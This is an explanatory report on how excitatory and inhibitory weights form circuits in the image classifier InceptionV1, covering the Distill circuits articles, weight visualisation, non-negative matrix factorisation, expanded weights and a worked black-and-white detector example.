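# Circuits in convolutional networks: how excitatory and inhibitory weights build visual detectors

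## Convolutional networks, their features and what a circuit is

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes in an image and outputs a label, such as "Siberian husky". The image passes through a stack of layers, each made up of many small detectors, or neurons. Every neuron computes its output from the outputs of the layer before it. A training algorithm, not an engineer, sets the weights, which are the numbers that govern these computations. The algorithm runs through a large set of labelled images and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. People usually see the finished network as a black box.

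In 2020 and 2021, a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published a series of articles about the image classifier InceptionV1 in the online journal *Distill*. They tried to read the network's weights directly to find out how a detector for a curve or a dog's head arises from simpler detectors in earlier layers. They called a readable part of the network a circuit. How much of a trained network consists of such circuits is still an open question, and judging the evidence requires some understanding of what a single neuron computes.

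### From pixels to a neuron's output

A computer stores a colour image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. The simplest kind of network arranges all the numbers in one long row. In *Lecture 5* of Stanford's computer vision course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) do this with an image of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 3,072 numbers. They point out that this destroys the image's spatial structure, since the row doesn't show which pixels were neighbours.

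A convolution keeps neighbouring pixels together by sliding a small grid of weights over the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and then adds a constant, the bias. The grid covers a small area but spans all the channels, so it has a separate set of weights for red, green and blue. In the University of Minnesota's *Lecture 7 Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 5-by-5 grid on a colour image has 75 weights. It fits onto a 32-by-32 image in 28 by 28 positions, and the 784 results form a map of where in the image the grid's pattern appears.

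That whole map belongs to one neuron. In a convolutional network "neuron" (or "unit") means one channel of a layer, computed with the same weights at every position, so a neuron that responds to vertical edges responds to them in the top left corner and the bottom right alike. At any one position its output is

output = ReLU(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are the inputs under the grid, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, passes positive values on and turns negative values into zero. When the output is above zero the neuron is active, or "fires", and the size of the output is its activation. The next layer treats these maps just as the first layer treats red, green and blue.

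Lecture slides from MIT contain an example small enough to check by hand. The image is a single row of ten pixels, with 1 for bright and 0 for dark: 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. The grid has three weights, −1, +1 and −1, and there is no bias. Three of its eight stops look like this:

| Pixels under the grid | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | −1 + 0 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
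| 0, 1, 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

Over the full row the sums are −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0, and ReLU leaves only the 1 above zero. The three weights therefore detect an isolated bright pixel. The pixel in the middle of the bright run is just as bright, but its two bright neighbours bring the sum there down to −1.

The bias shifts the threshold. A bias of +1 raises every sum by one, so this neuron fires even over the blank stretch at the right end of the row, while a bias of −1 stops it from firing anywhere on this image.

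### Excitatory and inhibitory weights

A weight is excitatory if it is positive, so that activity in the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's input, and inhibitory if it is negative, so that the same activity lowers it. The sign alone determines the direction of the effect because ReLU keeps the earlier neuron's output from falling below zero. A neuron whose incoming weights are all negative therefore needs a positive bias to fire. Such a neuron is active by default and stops firing when the earlier neurons become active.

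The first layer is an exception because its inputs can be negative. InceptionV1 first subtracts the average from the pixel values, so a pixel darker than average becomes a negative number, and multiplying it by a negative weight raises the neuron's input. At this layer, a negative weight on the red channel means that less red than average raises the neuron's input, which differs from inhibition by an active neuron.

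The terms "excitatory" and "inhibitory" come from neuroscience, but in this report they describe weights rather than neurons. Neuroscientists treat most biological neurons as either exciting the cells they connect to or inhibiting them. An artificial neuron, however, can excite one neuron in the next layer and inhibit another. It can even do both to the same neuron, because the connection between two neurons in a convolutional network is usually a grid of weights, one for each relative position, and the grid can contain both positive and negative weights.

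### InceptionV1 and its first five layers

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet. The team entered it in that year's ImageNet challenge, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. It won with an error of 6.67%, the share of test images for which the right label was missing from its top five guesses. That figure comes from averaging the outputs of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. The circuits work concerns a single network, and one network given one crop of each image had an error of 10.07%.

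InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights and around 10,000 neurons. It starts with ordinary convolutions, followed by "Inception modules". Each module runs convolutions of several sizes and a pooling step (which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood) side by side, then stacks the results into one layer. To save computation, the module reduces the number of incoming channels with 1-by-1 convolutions before applying the 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 convolutions.

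The *Distill* articles concentrate on the first five layers, which hold 1,056 neurons. The last column of the table gives the width of the image patch that can affect a neuron at one position. This width follows from the sizes of the grids and pooling steps in Szegedy and colleagues' design.

| Layer | Grid of weights | Neurons | Patch of image, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 7 |
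| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 | 256 | up to 59 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 | 480 | up to 91 |

Most neurons in conv2d0 are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter responds to an edge or a few stripes at one angle and one exact position. A colour-contrast detector responds to a change from one colour to a nearly complementary one, such as blue to yellow. The Gabor filters tend to come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, so each fires on patterns that cannot activate the other.

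The "complex" Gabor detectors in conv2d1 each receive excitatory weights from a pair of Gabor filters that respond to the same edge orientation but with opposite sides dark. They therefore respond to an edge whichever side of it is dark.

Simple shapes first appear in conv2d2, where about a quarter of the layer detects short lines and other features detect tiny curves and corners. The 3-by-3 grid builds these shapes by combining edges at neighbouring positions.

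In mixed3a there are fuller curves, small circles and triangles, and also a black-and-white detector, which responds to the absence of colour.

Boundaries between objects dominate mixed3b, alongside spirals, parting fur and crude heads, though many of its neurons fit no short description.

InceptionV1 is long out of date as a classifier, but researchers return to it because so many of its neurons already have descriptions that new work can challenge. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) re-examined the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large set. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies the same kind of tool to the parallel branches of the modules.

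### Features, families and circuits

The first claim in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the *Distill* series, is that features are the basic units of a network and that people can study and understand them. A feature is a property of the image that a neuron or a "direction" responds to. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If their activations are a₁, a₂ and so on, its value is d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + …, where the d's are fixed numbers. A single neuron is the special case in which one d is 1 and the rest are 0, and the essay mostly deals with single neurons.

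Features often come in families, which are groups in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. The curve detectors in mixed3b are a family. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

The second claim is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can also understand. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of the network. In a drawing of the network with a dot for each feature and a line for each connection, a circuit is some of the dots together with the lines between them, including their weights. The lines must be connections in the original network, not in a simplified model that imitates its behaviour. If the features are single neurons, the weight on a line is the weight (or grid of weights) that training produced. If they are directions u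 and v in neighbouring layers, it is the sum of uᵢWᵢⱼvⱼ over all pairs of neurons, where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j.

Many of the circuits in the essay have fewer than a dozen features. One ends in a car detector in mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network. Its excitatory weights from a window detector are at the top of the grid, and those from a wheel detector are at the bottom, so the car detector fires most strongly when windows are above wheels.

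The second claim depends on the first. A reader cannot interpret a weight of 0.3 from neuron 12 to neuron 98 without knowing what both neurons detect, and if either neuron is mislabeled, the explanation of the weight will be wrong too. Choosing a circuit also means leaving out parts of the network. The curve detectors, for example, have a long tail of small weights whose role Olah and colleagues say they do not understand.

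They call their claims deliberately speculative, including a third, that similar features and circuits form in other networks. They compare them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which turned out badly wrong. They support their claims with worked examples and thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. They also acknowledge published work by sceptics, who argue that networks respond mostly to texture and local pattern, and that a neuron that seems to stand for an object may track something that merely goes along with it. For example, a neuron that responds to fur will fire on most photographs of dogs, so someone who looked only at those photographs could mistake it for a dog detector and might never discover the error.

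### Putting a name to a neuron

Researchers mainly use two tools to name what a neuron detects. The simpler one is dataset examples, where they run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that make the neuron fire. These examples show how the neuron behaves on real images, but not which part of each photograph matters.

Feature visualisation, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert set out in *Feature Visualization* (2017), addresses that gap. The method starts with random noise and computes how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation. It then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps. The result is a picture of what excites the neuron. It gives causal evidence that photographs lack, because each change to the image was made to increase the neuron's activation.

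Done naively, this fills the image with fine-grained noise that the neuron responds to strongly but that never occurs in a photograph. Researchers suppress the noise by penalising fine detail, or by jittering, rotating and rescaling the image between steps so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A stronger remedy is to use a second model trained on photographs to make the image more realistic, but then it is hard to tell what came from the neuron and what came from the second model.

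A single optimised image can also show only part of what a neuron responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give the example of neuron 143 in layer mixed4a, whose optimised image shows eyes and downward curves and looks like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to fur. Dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. However, rewarding differences can itself introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

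Dataset examples need similar care because the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly may look far more uniform than those that activate it less. Gorton therefore divides the range from zero to a neuron's highest activation into ten equal intervals and draws photographs at random from each.

Even with both tools, some neurons are hard to name. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, the pictures for layer 5b, the last Inception module, are mostly nonsensical collages. Other neurons have clear pictures but respond to several unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic. One in mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading features over shared neurons.

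This is why they define features as directions, with the single neuron as a special case. This definition makes the first claim harder to refute, since a neuron that makes no sense may just be the wrong direction to examine. It also makes the claim harder to apply, because a layer has a fixed number of neurons but infinitely many directions. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to select the meaningful ones. They found that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than single neurons do, which is a fair reason to start with neurons.

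## How to read the weights between hidden layers

A researcher who knows what two connected neurons detect can read the weight between them as a rule, such as "a window near the top counts towards a car". But one neuron can have thousands of incoming weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights* how the *Distill* group chose which weights to examine and how it drew them. They compare a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which holds all of its instructions in a form that nobody can read directly. As far as they knew, nobody before the circuits project had matched the weights between hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output) to meaningful algorithms.

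### Ranking and drawing a neuron's inputs

The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array:

[relative x position, relative y position, input channel, output channel]

The positions are relative to the spot where the network is computing the later neuron. Conv2d2 has a 3 by 3 grid, 64 input channels and 192 output channels, for a total of 110,592 weights.

The first step is to pick one output neuron. For a neuron in conv2d2, that leaves 576 weights, with one 3-by-3 grid for each of the 64 neurons in the previous layer. A neuron in mixed3b with 5-by-5 grids still has 6,400 weights, because it receives input from all 256 neurons of mixed3a.

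The next step is to rank the inputs, usually by the L2 norm of each grid, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Adding the weights themselves would let positive and negative values cancel, as two made-up 3-by-3 grids show. The first has 0.3 down its left column, 0 down the middle and −0.3 down the right, so its weights add up to 0, but its L2 norm is about 0.73. The second has 0.1 everywhere, which adds up to 0.9 and gives an L2 norm of 0.3. Only the norm ranks the first grid higher, which fits its much stronger effect on images where the left side differs sharply from the right.

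The researcher then draws the grids of the highest-ranked inputs, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones, and puts a feature visualisation of the earlier neuron beside each grid. For example, neuron 345 in mixed3b detects vertical boundaries between objects. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), its strong inputs include neurons in mixed3a that fire where fine texture meets coarse or smooth texture. The grids for these inputs have a vertical line of positive weights, so a change of texture anywhere along that line excites neuron 345. It also receives excitation from detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, which are also signs of a boundary between objects.

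A drawing like this shows perhaps half a dozen inputs out of 256 and leaves out many small weights. The interactive diagrams in the *Distill* articles list the 50 strongest inputs of each neuron, so a reader can at least check whether the inputs in a drawing are typical.

### Why hidden weights need pictures

Researchers have long published pictures of first-layer weights. A conv2d0 neuron's weights for red, green and blue can be shown together as one small coloured patch. In the slides for his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes these weights as "contextualized automatically", because everyone already knows what a red, green or blue input stands for.

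A grid of weights from neuron 89 in conv2d2 has no built-in meaning, so readers need the feature visualisation beside it to interpret the weights. Voss and colleagues compare this visualisation to a variable name that someone reverse engineering a program gives to a stored value to keep track of it.

Reading weights is slow because someone has to study the neurons first. In 2020 Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in early vision. Most of the connections the group could read with any confidence were therefore in the first few layers.

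A researcher can also group the same weights by position instead of by input neuron, collecting the weights from all the input neurons at one position in the grid. These weights form a direction, and feature visualisation can produce an image for a direction just as it does for a single neuron. Voss and colleagues made one such image per position for the car detector described earlier, and the images showed windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. This method gives a quick overview of the whole neuron, but it fails if several unrelated things excite the neuron at the same position, because a single image can't show them separately.

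### Reducing many inputs to a few factors

Often many of the inputs do nearly the same job. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) groups them. The *Distill* authors use a "one-sided" version, which approximates the weight from input channel c at position p as

W(p, c) ≈ s₁(p)·g₁(c) + s₂(p)·g₂(c) + …

Each g is a group of input channels, with numbers for how much each channel belongs to it, and these numbers can't be negative. Each s is a grid of weights for the group as a whole, which can contain both positive and negative values. A small invented example has four input neurons and only two positions:

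| Position | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Right | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Two factors, each a group with a simple spatial pattern, reproduce the table's eight weights exactly. One is the group 0.6A + 0.3B, which excites on the left and inhibits on the right. The other is the group 0.4C + 0.2D, which does the reverse. The match is only approximate with real weights.

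If negative numbers were allowed, a single factor, 0.6A + 0.3B − 0.4C − 0.2D, would be enough, with +1 on the left and −1 on the right. That is more compact but harder to understand, because it combines neurons with opposite effects. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) reports the same trade-off from applying NMF to activations, which suit the method because ReLU keeps them at or above zero. The non-negative groups represented the data less efficiently but seemed more independent and more meaningful.

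Before naming any neurons, a researcher can use NMF to reduce all the input channels to three factors and display them as red, green and blue, so that each neuron's weights become one small coloured picture. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) did this in *Weight Banding* for the last convolutional layer of several networks and found horizontal stripes in nearly every neuron. The pattern was so uniform that they first took it for a bug. When they trained a network on images turned by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the pattern came from the images and not from the code. The coloured pictures were enough to reveal the stripes, but they don't show what the stripes connect.

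Within a circuit, NMF works best on families of neurons that share inputs. For instance, the texture-change detectors that feed neuron 345 largely reduce to two factors arranged in different spatial patterns. Voss and colleagues list several drawbacks of NMF.

An NMF factor can mix detectors for different features. NMF groups inputs by the similarity of their weights, and neuron 345 receives nearly the same grid of weights from detectors for fine texture on the left as from detectors for fine texture on the right. NMF therefore puts these opposite detectors in one factor, which is then as hard to name as a polysemantic neuron.

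Factors also combine neurons, but ReLU acts on each neuron separately. In the example above, the group 0.6A + 0.3B has the value 1.2 if A fires at 2 and B at 0, and also if A fires at 1 and B at 2. Tracing the circuit back another layer therefore requires splitting the group into its neurons again.

Finally, factorising each neuron separately gives each one its own set of groups. This makes it hard to understand a whole layer unless the researcher translates the groups back into neurons, which are the same in every factorisation.

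### Expanded weights

Sometimes the informative connection is between neurons that are two or more layers apart. Expanded weights summarise the routes between them. Suppose an early neuron with activation x connects to two neurons in the middle layer with weights v₁ and v₂, and those connect to a later neuron with weights w₁ and w₂. Leaving out all other inputs, the later neuron receives

b + w₁·ReLU(b₁ + v₁x) + w₂·ReLU(b₂ + v₂x)

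If we delete the two ReLUs and collect the terms that contain x, we get a constant plus (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)·x. The number in brackets is the expanded weight. We compute it by multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products. With more neurons in the middle layer, the sum has more terms, and for whole layers the calculation is a matrix multiplication.

For example, let v₁ = 0.5 and w₁ = 0.4. Both weights are excitatory, so the first route contributes 0.20. Let v₂ = −0.2 and w₂ = −0.3. On this second route, the early neuron inhibits an inhibitor, so the product is positive, +0.06. The expanded weight is the sum of the two, 0.26. The second route contributes its 0.06 only when the second middle neuron is firing, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent changes nothing.

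In a convolutional network, the positions also add up. One step left in the first grid followed by one step right in the second leads back to the centre, so the centre of the expanded grid includes that route and every other route that ends there. Two 3-by-3 grids expand into a 5-by-5 grid.

Voss and colleagues avoid multiplying the weights out by hand. They replace each non-linear step with the closest linear one and use software to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the later neuron's input changes as the earlier neuron's activation rises. In a purely linear network, this rate equals the expanded weight. With this method, they also don't need to know how the program stores its weights.

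Expanded weights can be simpler than the layers they summarise. For instance, neuron 208 in mixed3b has several strong inputs from mixed3a, but its expanded weights from conv2d2 reduce to a single requirement that the centre has no colour.

Weights expanded over several layers often form smooth patterns, which Voss and colleagues compare to pictures of electron orbitals but don't know how to interpret. Some of the smoothness may come from the arithmetic, because neighbouring entries in an expanded grid are computed from many of the same weights. It would therefore be risky to draw strong conclusions from it.

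Expanded weights leave out the ReLUs between layers. "High-Low Frequency Detectors" concedes that a network without ReLUs is "not a great approximation" of the real one. It uses expanded weights only to show how an early neuron would have affected a later one if the neurons in between had fired.

### Reading across a bottleneck

Expanded weights are most often used to deal with bottleneck layers, the 1-by-1 convolutions that precede the larger ones in an Inception module. This use is so routine that a reader of the diagrams may not notice it. In Szegedy and colleagues' design, the 5-by-5 branch of mixed3a first reduces the 192 channels of conv2d2 to 16, then computes 32 neurons from those 16. These two steps use 15,872 weights, while a direct 5-by-5 convolution would use 153,600.

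The bottleneck neurons are hard to understand because just 16 neurons have to carry everything that the branch needs from the 192 in conv2d2. Voss and colleagues say that such neurons are often polysemantic. They multiply the two sets of weights together and draw the connection from conv2d2 straight to mixed3a, because a drawing that stopped at the bottleneck would show weights to neurons that nobody could name. The first convolution is 1 by 1, so the expanded grid is still 5 by 5.

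This method ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck. The product is the correct rate of change whenever the bottleneck neurons on the route are active. When one of them is inactive, its route carries nothing, but the product still includes it. The *Distill* diagrams treat the two convolutions as one set of weights anyway, so the grids drawn for the 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 branches of mixed3a and mixed3b are approximations, including those from mixed3a to the boundary detector above.

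A neat factorisation is also less impressive when there is a bottleneck between the layers. If all the weights pass through a small set of intermediate neurons, they already consist of a limited number of channel patterns, which is much the same structure that NMF is meant to find. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* raises this concern about its own factors and answers it by recovering similar factors in other networks without that bottleneck, which is fairly convincing for this family of neurons.

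### When opposite influences cancel

Ignoring a ReLU can completely hide a strong connection. The standard example is the boundary detector mixed3b 345, which responds to a vertical change of texture in either direction and so receives excitation from two opposite sets of detectors in mixed3a. Neuron 89 in conv2d2 strongly influences both sets, but the expanded weights from neuron 89 to neuron 345 are close to zero.

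Voss and colleagues show this in a diagram without giving figures, but simple invented numbers are enough to reproduce it. Let detector L receive a weight of +1 from neuron 89 on the left and −1 on the right. Let detector R receive the opposite: −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Both excite the boundary detector with a weight of 0.5, and all biases are zero. The expanded weight for the left side is then

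(+1 × 0.5) + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

and the same happens on the right. The real network, with its ReLUs, behaves quite differently:

| Neuron 89, left | Neuron 89, right | L after ReLU | R after ReLU | Input to boundary detector | Prediction from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The boundary detector's input is half the absolute difference in texture between the two sides. Neuron 89 matters on every image where the texture changes, but the expanded weights make it look as if it has no effect. A more careful linear approximation wouldn't help. Adding texture on the left raises the input if the left side already has more texture and lowers it if the right side does, so no single weight can describe both cases.

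The same problem should arise wherever a neuron responds to either of two opposite patterns. Expanding the weights of the complex Gabor detectors in conv2d1 back to the pixels, for example, also makes each pair of opposite filters largely cancel. Expanded weights are therefore least trustworthy for neurons of this kind, which are common in early vision, and a near-zero expanded weight is not evidence that two neurons are unconnected.

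The simplest precaution is to add up the positive and negative routes separately, as "High-Low Frequency Detectors" does. In the example, this gives +0.5 and −0.5 for each side instead of a single 0. The two sums show that there is a connection, but not when it excites and when it inhibits.

Voss and colleagues suggest three other remedies, all of which keep the ReLUs and use gradients. The first is to compute the gradient on a particular image. With texture only on the left, L is active and R is inactive, so the gradient for the left side is +0.5. With texture only on the right, R is active and the gradient for the left side is −0.5. Averaging the two would give zero again, so the second remedy keeps such cases apart by collecting gradients from many images and factorising them into a few typical cases. The third is to search for the largest gradient that any image can produce, which gives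 the "best case" for excitation.

They left the details to a future article. Distill's index of the series lists nine articles, and none of them is that one.

Later work takes other approaches to the problem. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) introduces a way of splitting a single image into the part that excites a feature and the part that inhibits it, so that each can be examined separately. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, change the network itself. They argue that functions like ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, make it hard to trace how weights build features, so they instead use layers that multiply two weighted sums together. This makes the weights easier to analyse, but it doesn't help with networks already trained with ReLUs, such as InceptionV1.

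### Weights, activations and attributions

The gradient remedies show what the network does on a given image rather than what it could do. A weight is fixed once training ends, while an activation belongs to one image and one position. An attribution is the share of a later neuron's activation on that image that a researcher credits to an earlier neuron. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calculates it by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the rate at which the output rises with that activation. Between adjacent layers, this equals activation times weight as long as the later neuron is active.

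A large weight can matter little if its input rarely fires. Suppose one input has a weight of 0.8 but fires on one image in a thousand, and another has a weight of 0.2 and fires on every second image, both with an activation of 1. The average attribution is 0.0008 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the second contributes 125 times as much on average. On the rare image where both fire, however, the first contributes four times as much as the second. Which input is more important depends on whether someone wants to explain typical behaviour or that particular image.

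The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. If we double a neuron's incoming weights and its bias, its activation doubles, because ReLU passes positive values on unchanged. If we then halve its outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same input as before. The neuron's attributions stay the same, but it can rank lower when we sort the next layer's inputs by weight.

A large weight can be misleading, as recent measurements on a small language model show. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from 2026, multiplies the model's matrices together to get direct weights from each piece of text to each possible next piece, which is the same operation as expanding weights across a bottleneck. The largest weight from "IN" favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the network outweighed it, and its estimated effect on the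 predictions was about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN". But in the same network, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were, sensibly, to pieces of Chinese characters. Ranking weights by size therefore works sometimes, but the weights alone don't show when.

Misleading weights have influenced how researchers study newer networks. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say they turned to attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced its output for one specific input, mainly to avoid such weights. They also say that the most ambitious form of the research still requires an account that holds for all inputs, which an attribution graph doesn't provide. The *Distill* articles contain no measurement comparable to "IN", so we can't tell from them how many of InceptionV1's large expanded weights are misleading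 in this way.

The 2018 article says there is no clearly right way to compute attributions. It also smooths the gradients of InceptionV1's max-pooling steps, which otherwise produce noise and checkerboard patterns.

Activation times gradient also misses inhibitory inputs that are silent. A silent neuron has an activation of zero, so its attribution is zero whatever its weight. Suppose a detector fires unless one of its inhibitory inputs is active. On an image that makes it fire strongly, all of those inputs may be silent. Their attributions would then be zero, even though the detector fires because they are silent. The negative weights still show the inhibition, so weights are the better starting point for studying a neuron that detects the absence of something.

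## The black-and-white detector

In mixed3a there is a neuron that fires when its patch of the image contains no colour. Olah and colleagues described its circuit in 2020. Almost all of its large weights are negative, and they come from neurons that respond to colours. Olah and colleagues sum it up as, roughly,

NOT(colour feature 1 OR colour feature 2 OR …)

so any one of the colour features is enough to silence it.

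Few circuits in InceptionV1 can be described this briefly, which makes this one a good test of how much the signs of the weights explain. They explain a lot here, but not what makes the neuron fire.

### From colour contrast to no colour

The first layers detect colour by comparing one colour with another. Colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters together make up 85% of conv2d0, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Conv2d1 has colour-contrast detectors that tolerate more variation in the pattern, and conv2d2 adds centre-surround detectors, which respond when the middle of a patch differs in colour from the area around it. Mixed3a is the first layer where Olah and colleagues found neurons that compare a colour with the absence of colour.

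Colour also takes a partly separate route through the network. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) analysed the weights between the first two convolutional layers of one version of InceptionV1, ignoring their signs. The strongest pattern in the connections separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones. The same split appeared in a copy trained on Places365, a dataset of place photographs, so it doesn't depend on ImageNet's categories.

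*Branch Specialization* counts nine neurons in mixed3a that compare colour with its absence. All nine are in the 5-by-5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. The article puts the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 100 million. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, because the people who noticed the pattern also assigned the labels, but chance is still a very poor explanation.

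The branch affects how we should read the detector's weights, because several steps lie between conv2d2 and the detector. A configuration file from MIT CSAIL, for a version of the network that runs in the deep-learning program Caffe, lists them in order:

1. A normalisation step scales each response down according to how active the neighbouring channels are.
2. A max-pooling step keeps the largest response in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood.
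3. A 1-by-1 convolution reduces the 192 channels to the 16 of the bottleneck, followed by a ReLU.
4. A 5-by-5 convolution computes the branch's 32 neurons, followed by another ReLU.

The detector therefore has 16 × 25 = 400 weights of its own, all from bottleneck neurons. The *Distill* diagrams instead show its 192 × 25 = 4,800 expanded weights from conv2d2. The finding that almost all the large weights are negative applies to these expanded weights, which are products of trained weights and leave out the bottleneck's ReLU.

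The max-pooling step already performs part of the OR, because one small coloured spot is enough to produce a high value for its whole neighbourhood.

### How a neuron computes NOT and OR

Suppose a detector has two inputs, each 1 if its colour is present and 0 if it isn't. Both weights are −1 and the bias is 0.5.

| Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Weighted sum plus bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
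| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 |

The neuron fires only in the top row. We can describe that row as "it is not the case that colour 1 or colour 2 is present", or as "colour 1 is absent and colour 2 is absent". These mean the same thing, by a rule that logicians call De Morgan's law:

NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2) = (NOT colour 1) AND (NOT colour 2)

The left side matches how the weights appear in a diagram, as a list of inputs that can each stop the neuron from firing. The right side shows more clearly that every colour must be absent for the neuron to fire.

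Negative weights don't guarantee this logic, though. If we keep the bias at 0.5 and weaken both weights to −0.3, one colour leaves a sum of 0.2 and the neuron still fires. Both colours together bring the sum to −0.1, and it doesn't fire. The neuron therefore computes NOT(colour 1 AND colour 2). This is a much weaker condition, but a diagram of the weights would still show two negative inputs. With twenty such inputs, the neuron would fire as long as no more than one was active.

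Whether one colour is enough to silence the neuron depends on how large the weights are relative to the positive input they have to overcome. Olah and colleagues describe the weights but give no figure for that input. Their formula could be a good approximation, or the neuron might still fire when a fair amount of colour is present.

### A worked example with one pixel

A slightly larger toy version shows how colour features can cover every colour. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration and are not the network's real weights. Take one pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b between 0 and 1, and four colour units:

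red = ReLU(r − (g + b)/2)

cyan = ReLU((g + b)/2 − r)

blue = ReLU(b − (r + g)/2)

yellow = ReLU((r + g)/2 − b)

The detector subtracts all four from a bias of 0.5:

detector = ReLU(0.5 − (red + cyan + blue + yellow))

| Pixel | (r, g, b) | Red | Cyan | Blue | Yellow | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any grey | (v, v, v) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pure red | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
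| Pure green | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bluish green | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pale pink | (0.8, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dark red | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The bluish green pixel shows why each colour axis needs two opposite units. Only the cyan unit responds to it. Without that unit, nothing would inhibit the detector, which would output 0.5 for this strong colour, the same as for grey.

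The ReLUs in the red and cyan units turn "more red than average" and "less red than average" into two separate positive signals, so the detector can subtract both. If one signed number, r − (g + b)/2, replaced the two units and had a weight of −1, the detector would fail on the bluish green pixel. The number there is −0.75, so subtracting it would raise the detector's output to 1.25, well above its response to any grey.

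For the same reason, no neuron in conv2d0 can be a black-and-white detector. A plain mid-grey image lies halfway between a plain red one, (1, 0, 0), and a plain cyan one, (0, 1, 1). A weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant therefore gives grey the average of its values for red and cyan, which can't be higher than both. The final ReLU never reverses the order of two sums, so it can't make grey's output the highest. A black-and-white detector needs at least one layer of colour detectors below it. The toy version needs only one such layer, so the argument doesn't explain why the detector appears as late as mixed3a.

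Four units are enough to detect every colour, even though none of them is dedicated to green. Pure green activates the cyan and yellow units at 0.5 each. For all four units to be inactive, r must equal (g + b)/2 and b must equal (r + g)/2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives r = b, and then g must equal them both, so only greys leave all four units inactive.

The detector's output is also graded. Pale pink lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2, whereas a formula made of NOT and OR can only be true or false. Dynamically Typed describes this behaviour more closely, explaining that the more colour features an image contains, the less likely it is to be black and white. However, the same summary says that the negative weights inhibit the colour features, when it is the colour features that inhibit the detector.

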